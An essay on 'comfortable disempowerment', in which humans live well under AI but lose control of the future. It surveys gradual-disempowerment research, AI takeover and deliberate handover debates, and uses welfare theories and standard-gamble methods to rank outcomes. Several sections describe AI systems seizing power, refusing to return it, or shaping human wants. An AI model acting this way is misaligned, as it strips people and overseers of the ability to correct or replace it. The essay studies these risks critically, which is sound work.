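# Comfortable but powerless human survival under AI: how to rank it and whether faster AI makes it likelier

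## How people could lose influence and still live well

Comfortable disempowerment is a possible outcome of AI development in which people live long, well-provided lives but cannot steer the long-run future. A family in such a world might have a large apartment, excellent medicine and no need to work. Every few years they would vote for politicians who take their policies from AI advisers. The machine economy would be hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's economy, and it would grow towards ends that neither they nor their neighbours chose or could change. Much of this picture comes from David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led a team at the AI company Anthropic. In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2025), Duvenaud suggested that people might spend a long period "enjoying our luxury apartments" while the machine economy kept growing.

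Duvenaud and five others gave the idea its present form in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes how people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces human work and judgement, without any AI system plotting or seizing anything. It credits earlier writers for parts of the idea. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the slow erosion of human potential and values among the ways a civilisation could fail, and in 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machines pursue whatever people can measure instead of what they want. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, accepted a version of the 2025 paper under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. By October 2026, CBS News had covered the subject for a general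 audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that today's economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned. They use "alignment" for the degree to which any system, from a piece of software to a national economy, satisfies what people want. One reason they give is that people steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions depend on people. A firm needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can treat them too badly without damaging itself. They think this dependence matters more than deliberate control, and that its importance is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

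The paper uses the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all help to deliver it, mostly for their own benefit, because the buyer can pay. The buyer can pay mainly because the buyer can do useful work. People make most things, and they make them for other people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century.

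Earlier machines left this circle intact because they took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to harder ones. A calculator still needed someone who knew what to calculate. An AI system that can both do the arithmetic and judge when and why to do it leaves workers with much less to move on to. The change may not feel like a loss at first. Kulveit and colleagues plot a simplified trajectory in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before it is complete.

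People would hand over so much control to AI mostly because their competitors were doing it. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision is slower and more expensive than one that does not. Companies can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas training a human expert takes years, and employing one brings payroll taxes and safety rules that hardly apply to machines. Young people who expect a profession to disappear stop training for it, and the resulting shortage is a further reason to automate. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this might look from the inside. In its scenario, the first firms and politicians to rely on AI do well. Later, a company board overrules its AI system, and its share price plummets because the system had the better strategy. Officials who want to change a public service discover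 that they no longer understand the software that runs it.

People could start to lose influence before machines can replace anyone outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, points out that workers will probably first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more productive, but the assistants pull their output away from what their human members value, economically and culturally important work starts to reflect those values less while humans are still nominally doing it.

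Governments depend on their citizens for money and force. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told Wiblin. Kulveit and colleagues find a partial precedent in rentier states, whose governments live off oil or similar income, need little tax from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would need its citizens even less. Its citizens would also lose a safeguard, since human soldiers and police officers can refuse orders or be overwhelmed by crowds.

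Culture is the least intuitive of the three cases. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing to spread. Until now, all ideas and customs have needed people to spread them, which limited the harm they could do, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, pass on and select cultural material themselves, so an idea could thrive while harming people, and spread faster than they learn to resist it.

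### How one loss feeds another

These institutions might keep each other in check. Governments regulate markets, and voters with strong views about human dignity can restrain both. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can just as easily do harm. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to win favorable laws and public attitudes, and firms that profit from automation could do the same.

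They also argue that the remedies can themselves weaken people's influence. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. That replaces lost wages, but it also makes citizens depend on the state, which used to depend on their earnings and therefore had to bargain with them. Their income now relies on the government's continued goodwill, just as its own reasons for goodwill are weakening. Similarly, if people ask the state to protect culture from machine influence, it gains power over how they vote by deciding what they may read.

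Well-behaved AI systems would therefore not be enough. Even if each system did exactly what its owner asked, the combined effect of those requests could take society somewhere none of the owners wanted to go. According to the paper, no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The argument is a chain of conditionals, and critics have disputed different steps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. The argument does depend on this, because if AI stalled well short of replacing most human work, institutions would still need people and the later steps would not follow. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, disputes the starting point, arguing that the framework needs institutions to be well enough aligned today for their corrective feedback to work.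 Kulveit and colleagues say they are not claiming that institutions satisfy everyone or act justly, and the core of their case survives the objection because even a bad government treats people better when it needs them. The objection is a bigger problem for their proposed remedies, most of which, from regulation to stronger democratic processes, depend on the institutions whose condition is in dispute. 80,000 Hours lists a more hopeful possibility, that advanced AI will itself help people deal with the problem, and says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios are.

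### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep a great deal of wealth, perhaps more than they have now, while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. They might receive income through company shares or government payments. Crime might fall and public services improve. Elections would continue but matter less and less. For culture, Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences than before, although their cultures are marginal within the surrounding states. They describe that kind of cultural outcome as "not obviously bad in and of itself".

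Absolute disempowerment means people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers might stop making goods for customers who account for a tiny share of total spending, leaving food and housing scarce while entertainment stays almost free. The state might come to treat its citizens as a nuisance to manage.

Comfortable disempowerment is the extreme form of relative disempowerment, and it is hard to value partly because it could turn into absolute disempowerment. In a scenario Duvenaud described to Wiblin, there is plenty for everyone for a long time, but after the machine economy has doubled enough times, some basic resource runs short. A family's acre of land then begins to look "criminally decadent", because the same acre could power millions of virtual beings whom the authorities find more deserving.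 Duvenaud does not treat this as certain. Keeping humans alive would cost so large an economy very little, and property rights might hold, so judging whether the comfort would last requires evidence about resources and institutions.

### Takeover and deliberate handover

Most writing on the dangers of AI has concerned a different route, AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against the intentions of the people who built them. Some researchers expect a takeover to be fatal. *The Problem* sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write there that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

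Whether people survive an AI takeover depends on what the AI systems do with power once they have it. Systems with no motive to kill people could leave them alive, possibly in comfort. But a gradual loss of influence could end in extinction, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. The two routes can also combine. Duvenaud thinks the single most likely future is one in which society gets some way into gradual disempowerment and then loses control of its AI systems more abruptly. The speed of the change and the presence of a hostile actor therefore don't determine whether people survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accordingly defines the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans by its result, which is that people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. It is harder to say what should count as meaningful influence.

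People might also give up control on purpose. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that many in San Francisco's AI industry see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better futures available. Teslo's most concrete example is the *AI 2040* scenario, although AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation that the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence by ten years. According to a footnote to the scenario, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold in the 2030s, partly through a Citizen's Dividend.

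The subject became a public dispute in November 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that executives at other companies were criticising a view they attributed to people at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the description. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that most AI companies and their leaders know that handing control to AI is unwanted, but doubts that they have anything better to offer. Mowshowitz thinks the only alternative that is no worse than a handover is not to build superintelligent AI.

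### Two evaluators and four outcomes

Whether comfortable disempowerment is good or bad depends on who is ranking it. A self-interested evaluator ranks outcomes by how well their own life goes. An impartial evaluator counts everyone's interests equally, including those of anyone who may live in the future.

It also depends on the alternatives. The best is flourishing, in which people survive, live well and keep real influence over a long-run future that goes well. All humans die in both kinds of extinction, but an AI civilisation carries on after extinction with an AI successor, while no civilisation follows extinction with no successor. The two need separate places in a ranking because some people would accept extinction with an AI successor. Teslo has heard people in San Francisco say that human disappearance would be fine if something better took our place. An employee of a large AI laboratory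 gave Teslo a more ordinary ranking, saying that permanent rule by AI was not his preferred outcome but was "still much better" than everybody dying.

The same outcome can look like success to a self-interested evaluator and near-total failure to an impartial one. The family in the apartment may have nearly everything that a self-interested person wants from the future. An impartial evaluator also has to consider what the machine economy does with all the resources the family does not control, over a period far longer than any of their lives. Kulveit and colleagues write that the process might never push the quality of life below today's level and would still be "an enormous loss of human potential". For that reason, they class permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any other permanent loss of most of the value the future could have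 had.

Wiblin asked Duvenaud whether the worry was about people and their children or about the rest of the universe going to waste. Duvenaud thought the two were "basically the same". In his view, it would be very odd for a civilisation to disempower and kill its people and then build a future they would have endorsed, so the sensible course is to keep control and let people decide. Wiblin was not persuaded that the two concerns always go together. Some things may be valuable whatever humans think of them, and AI systems may turn out to have experiences that matter in their own right, so machines could create a good future without consulting anyone. They could also fill the future with activity that no conscious being enjoys, a possibility that 80,000 Hours takes seriously. Duvenaud's answer works best for futures in which people die or suffer. If people stay comfortable, their own lives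 go about equally well whichever future the machines build, and the impartial evaluator's verdict depends on whether that future is good or filled with activity that no one enjoys.

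## Describing the outcome precisely enough to rank it

The word "disempowerment" covers outcomes that almost nobody would rank equally. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a paper that Leong (2024) introduced on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, for example by causing extinction. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, objected in the comments that Dung's definition combined two different futures. In one, people receive less than 1% of the world's income but enjoy a high standard of living and are generally treated well. In the other, AI systems keep them poor and oppressed forever. Barnett thought the comfortable future was acceptable and more or less what AI would bring by default, and the oppressive one much worse and less likely. He said that an argument showing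 only that one or the other will happen doesn't establish that something bad will happen.

Dung agreed that the definition could have been clearer, but said it mainly referred to perpetual oppression or extinction. Dung thought both of Barnett's futures would be significant, though ethically different, and that the ambiguity affected only the premise that misaligned AI systems would try to disempower people because doing so helps with many different goals. Someone who expects AI systems to compromise with people should consider the comfortable future much more likely than the oppressive one.

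Barnett was right about the definition, but the comfortable future has the same fault. "Less than 1% of income" describes people who direct 0.9% of everything and people who direct a billionth of it. People who receive good treatment may be free to object and leave, or AI systems may have brought them up never to want to. Relative disempowerment, the milder of the two degrees that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish, is just as broad. Before ranking an outcome, an assessor has to settle six questions:

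- How long do people live, and how well?
- How much power does each person have over their own life?
- Can people acting together change what their institutions do?
- What is their resource share, s, meaning the fraction of all the resources civilisation will ever use that people direct?
- Could people get lost influence back, and how soon?
- Who or what steers the future in their place?

### Power over people and power to live well

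*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of power. Power over someone is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, while power to do things is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, including those that make up a good life. A basketball coach has power over the players, choosing their positions and training, but the players consent and the coach uses that power to help them, so nobody would say the coach disempowers them.

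Bales, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, uses this distinction to describe three kinds of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people, incapacitation is the loss of people's power to build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. One party can gain power to do things without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while giving patients years of healthy life. AI systems could likewise become immensely capable without making it harder for people to run their own lives. This makes comfortable disempowerment possible, in which people are almost completely disenfranchised but suffer little or no incapacitation.

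It is less clear whether this outcome also involves domination. On one view Bales discusses, AI systems dominate people if they could interfere with them at will, even if they never do. Some philosophers deny that unused power disempowers anyone. Bales sets that dispute aside, but thinks that AI systems that benefit people only as a side effect of pursuing their own ends would still dominate them, and that this harm would have to be weighed against the benefits. A self-interested evaluator who cares only about how life feels might give unused power no weight in itself, but would still have reason to worry about it, because their comfort would last only as long as the AI systems did not use that power.

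People can also have plenty of control in one part of life and none in another. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. They stress the need to always ask who is in control and at what level. The family in the luxury apartment might choose where to live and what to study, while their city cannot change how its AI-run services work and humanity cannot change what the machine economy grows towards. If AI systems would supply comfort whatever people wanted, comfort is a foregone conclusion, and people who want it can get it without controlling anything.

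People have some collective control to lose, since voters can remove governments and workers can strike, but it is easy to exaggerate how much. Chin and colleagues mention the argument that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it, and Barnett wrote later in the discussion of Dung's paper that civilisation has never had much central control over its values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a reasonable standard, which is that people have a practical ability, through their institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. They need not supervise every decision or understand every machine. Holding regular elections does not guarantee that a country meets this standard, but a country could meet it after delegating nearly all its administration if it could still replace the administrators.

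For the same reason, it matters who or what steers the future. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, since well-aligned AI could be less selfish and more competent than people and could "increase our effective control of the situation". That is plausible if people still choose the goals and can change them. Otherwise, they may get more of what they once asked for but lose the ability to ask for something else. A small group could also use AI to rule everyone else. Most people would then be powerless even though humans still steered the future, so an assessor who asks only whether "humanity" has kept control would miss their loss of power.

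### Can an AI system act for someone without ending their agency?

Personal power is hardest to judge when AI systems do everything on people's behalf and know in advance what they will choose. LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov argues in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* that people could still be making their own decisions. The physical world already carries out everything we do according to exact laws, and most of us do not conclude that physics makes our choices. Suppose a superintelligence predicts which career a woman will choose and arranges it for her. To predict correctly, it has to work out what she would decide, so the outcome still depends on her. In an earlier post, *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, Nesov compares this to software. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and the meaning of that code still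 determines what the machine does, even if someone has deleted the original.

This only works if the woman is still herself. Nesov's test is to imagine all the life stories she could have had, under every possible set of influences, except those in which something rewrites her brain into a different one. Some of the remaining stories have no superintelligence, and in others she has harmless tools that help her think a little better. The decisions she would make across these stories, taken together, are the standard for which decisions are legitimately hers. An AI system follows her wishes if it acts on those decisions, but not if it acts on wants it has planted in her.

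An obvious weakness of the comparison with physics is that physics has no aims. One commenter on the earlier post noted that a superintelligence could arrange the circumstances of each decision so that people always decided as it wished. People would still be the immediate cause of their actions, but no longer the ultimate cause. Nesov answered that under manipulation that strong the original person is no longer present, so the decisions are not theirs. That keeps the principle intact, but the principle does not help an assessor find out whether anyone is manipulating people. Another commenter worried about a slower process, in which people who defer to AI never develop skills such as resisting short-term urges. Nesov replied that the argument was only meant to show that people could remain necessary.

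Nesov needs a line between influences that leave a person intact and influences that replace them. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reports finding no principled way to separate good counsel from manipulation. A plain fact can change what someone wants, and a good teacher cares what the pupil ends up believing, so we cannot define manipulation as trying to change someone's mind. Byrnes also argues that the better we can predict a person, the less sense it makes to credit them with free choices, because we can see what in their biology and surroundings produced each one. A standard close to Nesov's, what a person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions, seems worth considering to Byrnes, who does not know how to train the kind of AI in question to care about it.

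Nesov's argument shows that superintelligent help and human agency are compatible, so we should not assume that people have lost power over their own lives just because machines carry out their decisions. But it does not show that the two will occur together in practice, and it covers futures that many self-interested people would reject, since Nesov allows that people might exist only in the imagination of a superintelligence. A person can also make every decision about their own life and still have no say in what happens to the rest of the galaxy.

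### Whether people can get their influence back

How much influence people have now is a separate question from whether they can recover what they have lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses one number for people's effective influence at a given time and another for the probability that they avoid losing it permanently. A country that let AI run its ministries for twenty years, but kept trained officials and a working right to take over, would score low on the first and might score well on the second. Calling a loss permanent requires explaining why people cannot recover their influence, not just showing that they have failed to do so by some date.

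*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) offers one explanation. As governments shift between whichever problems attract attention and leave more of the work to AI, people get worse at deliberating and so delegate more, until they can no longer contest decisions. This plausibly explains how people could become dependent on AI, but it doesn't show that the dependence would be permanent. People can relearn skills if they have the time and a reason to. The loss becomes permanent only if something also stops them from using those skills, such as AI systems that refuse to hand power back or have already claimed the available resources.

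Ryan Greenblatt, another participant in the discussion of Dung's paper, suggested that whoever holds power after advanced AI arrives could keep it indefinitely, because rulers could be immortal and minds could be digital. Barnett doubted that any group would last that long without changing or decaying. Even if Barnett is right, power could pass from one set of AI systems to another without returning to people.

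The date of a recovery also matters differently to the two evaluators. If people regain control after 300 years, an impartial evaluator may regard the loss of control as a brief interruption. A self-interested evaluator would care about the recovery only if medicine had extended their life by centuries, because otherwise they would die before it happened.

### Three cases to compare

Three cases cover the differences that matter most for the ranking. All three are forms of comfortable disempowerment in which AI systems or AI-run institutions control society's direction and people have no realistic way to change that.

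In the large-share case, people direct 1% of all resources (s = 0.01) as they like. They still hold elections, but the results do not change the course of the machine economy. Duvenaud, speaking to Wiblin, compared this to kings, who began with absolute power and owned everything but ended up as figureheads with little freedom to act.

In the small-share case, people direct about one billionth of all resources, and Earth survives as their home. The figure is based on estimates of how few resources it might take to keep humanity comfortable. Bales describes a similar future in which people run a flourishing society on Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Bales leaves open whether to call this disempowerment, because the answer depends partly on how bad the outcome is. That depends on whether the AI civilisation is morally desirable and on whether morality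 always demands that more resources go to good ends.

Nesov expects something like the small-share case if AI development continues on its present course. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov argues that AI systems with even slight goodwill towards people would have little reason to restrict people's quality of life more than a small share of matter and computing power already would. The small share would still prevent any human from growing into a mind equal to the strongest AI systems. In the very distant future, as energy ran out everywhere, it would also limit how long individuals and civilisations could last.

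Even a billionth could be a great deal. Nesov estimates that civilisation could reach about 4 billion galaxies. If it used all of them equally, people would direct the equivalent of 40 million galaxies in the large-share case and four in the small-share case. If it never used more than the Sun's energy, a billionth would be only about twice the sunlight that falls on Earth.

In the shaped-preferences case, people are content because AI has formed their wants. They say they are happy and mean it. This case needs a careful definition, because outside influences shape everyone's wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences at face value when unequal power has shaped them, for example preferences about work or obedience. But it also points out that any system people interact with affects what they come to want. A definition that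 required only AI influence would therefore include nearly every future with AI.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) suggests a better criterion. It argues that satisfying a want that an AI system has induced is not the same as flourishing, because people also need meaningful options, an understanding of the consequences, and the ability to refuse, leave or revise their aims. In the shaped-preferences case, AI systems have formed people's wants in a way that takes these abilities away, so people don't seek a different arrangement and can't seriously consider one. This could happen whatever share of resources people direct. An assessor should therefore judge how bad the shaping itself is by comparing two futures that differ in the shaping but in which people direct the same share.

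### Measuring how far apart outcomes are

Ranking outcomes does not tell us how much risk is worth taking to get a better one. Health economists have the same problem when they compare illnesses, and one of their solutions is the standard gamble. It measures how likely the best outcome would have to be for someone to give up the outcome in question for a gamble between the best and the worst.

Suppose an assessor gives flourishing a value of 1 and extinction with no successor a value of 0. They then imagine choosing between the small-share case for certain and a gamble that leads to either flourishing or extinction. They would take the gamble if the chance of flourishing were 95% and refuse it if the chance were 60%. If they find both options equally good at 80%, they value the small-share case at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. They should therefore turn down a policy that would replace it with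 a 70% chance of flourishing and a 30% chance of extinction.

The assessor can now use the small-share case, valued at 0.8, to value the large-share case. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (Robinson, Breckons and colleagues, 2025) describes a chained version of the method, which replaces death with a less extreme outcome that people have already valued. If the assessor is indifferent between the large-share case and a gamble with a 50% chance of flourishing and a 50% chance of the small-share case, the large-share case is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

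Some people might think the shaped-preferences case is worse than extinction. *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D health state preference based data* explains how health researchers handle the same problem with severe illnesses. They make death the certain option and offer a gamble between full health and the severe illness. Here, an assessor would choose between certain extinction, valued at 0, and a gamble between flourishing, valued at 1, and the shaped-preferences case. An assessor who would need at least a 25% chance of flourishing to take the gamble values the shaped-preferences case at −1/3, because 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1/3) = 0. The health researchers would record −0.25 instead, a convention that stops any value from falling below −1.

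These numbers are less exact than they look. Robinson and colleagues asked 302 members of the British public to value life with seizures caused by a brain tumour. On average, respondents valued a life with one relatively mild seizure a year at 0.504, which implies they would accept about an even chance of death to escape it. Their answers also varied widely, with standard deviations above 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1 for single seizures lasting a day. There is no reason to expect people to be more consistent about the fate of civilisation.

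The method also doesn't correct for people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains and to misjudge probabilities. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, found strong loss aversion and misjudged probabilities among 99 students in Rotterdam. Standard gambles had given higher values than a method that asks how many years of life people would give up for better health, but the gap disappeared once the researchers corrected for both tendencies. If losses count twice as much as gains, and we ignore misjudged probabilities, their formula turns our assessor's 0.8 into 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 2 × 0.2), or about 0.67. But the formula assumes that people judge gains and losses relative to the certain outcome. Someone considering comfortable disempowerment may judge them relative to their life today, so the right correction is unclear.

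### Two mistakes to watch for

One mistake is to judge by living standards alone. Someone makes this mistake if they value all three cases equally and their only reason is the good housing and medicine. A self-interested evaluator might have grounds for ranking the cases close together, but would need to explain why they do not mind losing power over their own life and why they expect the comfort to last. Someone also makes this mistake if they treat high reported satisfaction as proof that people have lost nothing. Satisfaction could be highest in the shaped-preferences case, where AI systems have produced it.

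The other mistake is to treat a reversible loss as permanent. People make it when they infer permanent powerlessness from dependence on AI without explaining what prevents recovery. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people regain their influence early enough to flourish. Our assessor, who values permanent loss at 0.8, should value this situation at 0.9, so the mistake undervalues it by 0.1. For someone who values permanent loss at 0.1, the situation is worth 0.55, and the mistake undervalues it by 0.45. The mistake therefore distorts the ranking most for people who think permanent powerlessness is nearly as bad as extinction.

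## How a self-interested person would rank it

Someone who cares only about how their own life goes should rank comfortable disempowerment far above death and usually above life today. How close it comes to flourishing depends on what makes a life go well, which philosophers have never agreed on. Most of their theories fall into three families. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well when people get what they want. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

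### What each theory makes of lost control

For a hedonist, losing control matters only if it makes them feel worse. Someone in the small-share case, where people direct a billionth of all resources, might feel useless or grieve for the time when human decisions mattered. Those feelings would make their life worse, but if they faded, a hedonist would have no remaining objection to the outcome. The shaped-preferences case, in which AI has formed people's wants, could even be the best of the three, because the AI can make sure that nobody grieves. People who find that conclusion repellent have a reason to doubt hedonism.

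On desire theories, the ranking depends on what the person wanted. A woman who wants a good home and time with her friends can have both. If she also wants humanity to govern itself, she won't get that, but it is unclear whether this makes her own life worse. Derek Parfit gave a well-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You meet a sick stranger, hope they recover and never hear of them again. If they do recover, you have got what you wanted, yet your life seems no better. Many desire theorists therefore count only desires about one's own life. A wish for humans to steer distant galaxies would then not count, while a wish to be a citizen of a self-governing country might still count, since it concerns the kind of life the person leads.

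The shaped-preferences case is awkward for desire theorists because people in it get everything they want. Desire theorists could count only what people would want if they were well informed and unmanipulated. But that requires a way to tell manipulation from ordinary influence, which Nesov also needed and Byrnes could not find.

An objective-list theorist can say directly that something is missing, although how much depends on the list. Autonomy, in the sense of running one's own life, largely survives in the large-share and small-share cases. Achievement is more at risk. Machines have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s and people still devote their lives to chess, so an achievement can keep its value even when a machine could do better. The chess example is less reassuring for a biologist who wanted to cure a disease that a machine has already cured.

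Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) give control a still larger role. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, they treat agency as a requirement for well-being and argue that AI systems can deplete it while doing what people intend. In their simulations, truthful AI systems that never coerced anyone could still change people's goals drastically, even with a tenth to a hundredth as much influence as everything else acting on those people. If real systems behaved similarly, the shaped-preferences case could come about without anyone planning it. The three researchers assume that agency is necessary for well-being, which the simulations do not show and a hedonist would reject.

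### The experience machine

The best-known argument that feelings are not all that matters comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While inside, they would not know that none of it was real. If only experiences mattered, refusing to use the machine would be a mistake.

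Most people do refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers turned down Nozick's 1974 version. In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 71% turned down a shorter version. For decades, philosophers treated this reaction as a near-conclusive objection to hedonism.

Felipe De Brigard cast doubt on that in 2010 by asking students to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine all along and could choose to leave. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) lists three versions, each given to 24 students. When the student's real life was in a maximum-security prison, only 13% chose to leave. With no description of the real life, 54% did. When the real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. People who strongly valued reality should have chosen to become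 a real millionaire, so De Brigard concluded that many students simply preferred whatever life they already had. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) adds risk aversion as another possible explanation.

Weijers tried to remove this bias in the 2014 study by asking about a stranger who had already spent half their life in the machine, and 55% chose the machine for the stranger. In a later survey of 140 Americans, 42% said that accepting a permanent place in a machine would be the best thing for them. Another 101 people were given a version in which their friends and relatives had all accepted places in machines of their own, and 68% said they should accept. Much of the value people place on reality therefore seems to come from the other people in it.

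These samples are small, and the answers vary a great deal with the wording. About a third of those who refused in the 2014 study gave reasons that ignored the set-up, such as a fear that the machine would break down. The surveys make hedonism look more plausible than the original 84% suggested, but they do not establish it, since many people still chose reality after researchers tried to remove the bias.

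They are also weaker evidence about comfortable disempowerment than they seem. The machine takes away real friends and real surroundings, which people keep in the large-share and small-share cases. It does not obviously take away the sense of being in control, since Weijers told participants that they would still seem to make their own decisions. Hindriks and Douven tested a variant closer to the shaped-preferences case. They replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but leaves them in the real world, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. Almost half still refused to have their feelings changed, even though they would keep the people around them.

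Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which fits AI better. It would produce in the real world any result that its user would have produced. Its user could cure a disease without doing any of the work, and the cure would be real. Nozick found it disturbing that such machines would live our lives for us. A hedonist can reply that the patients are just as healthy either way. But the would-be biologist's complaint is that their life has lost something worth doing, and that complaint still holds even though the patients and the biologist's friends are real.

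### Running your own life and steering civilisation

Most people already live with almost no influence over civilisation. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Someone who lost that chance but could still choose their home, friends and occupation would hardly notice the difference from day to day. Losing those choices would change nearly every day of their life.

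Collective influence still has real value to each person. A citizen who never votes benefits from living under a government that has to worry about voters, and loses that protection if everyone's vote stops mattering. To a self-interested person, humanity's influence over its institutions is mostly insurance, and its value depends on how likely they are to need it. In the three cases the comfort lasts, so the insurance is never needed. In a real future the comfort might end, and a self-interested person should value the outcome less because of that risk.

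Having a say might also be satisfying in itself. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer studied this in Switzerland, where some cantons let citizens decide far more by referendum than others. In 2000 they reported, from interviews with about 6,000 residents, that people were happier in cantons with more direct democracy. Foreigners, who lived under the same governments but could not vote, benefited less, which suggested that taking part mattered as well as the policies it produced. But in 2008 David Dorn and colleagues used better controls for language and religion and found no robust effect. So there is little evidence that a larger say in politics makes people much happier. However, even the least democratic canton is democratic by world standards, so these studies don't measure how losing all influence would affect people.

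### What people pay to keep a decision

Economists have measured how much people will give up to keep control over their own affairs. People usually also have a practical reason to keep a decision, because they know what they want or think they will choose better than anyone else. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured the value of control apart from that reason. Participants could make a decision about a project themselves or hand it to a partner, and they stated the minimum effort the partner would have to put in before they would hand it over. At that minimum, keeping the decision and handing it over should have been equally attractive. The researchers then offered the same participants the lotteries that each option amounted to, with no decision attached. Most participants valued the lottery from handing over more highly, by about 17% on average,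 which means they had been giving up that much to stay in charge.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet either on answering a quiz question correctly themselves or on a partner answering a different one correctly. The researchers had already asked participants how likely they thought each correct answer was, so they could separate a wish for control from overconfidence. Given those beliefs, someone who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices. Participants did so in 64.9%, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to stay in control. Preferences varied considerably, and a 2012 draft of the paper reports that the most common premium was zero and that some participants preferred not to depend on themselves.

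Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) found the same split in a larger study, *Choosing (not) to choose*. They identified pairs of lotteries that each of their 1,422 participants valued equally, then asked what each person would pay to pick one rather than have someone else pick. Because the person valued both lotteries equally, a payment could only reflect a wish to choose. The average was 5.0% of the expected value. Of the participants, 53.8% paid to choose, 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and 27.1% paid to avoid choosing. The average fell by half when the alternative to choosing was a coin toss. People may resent losing a decision to another person more than to a mechanism, though an AI system with its own aims is not much like a coin toss.

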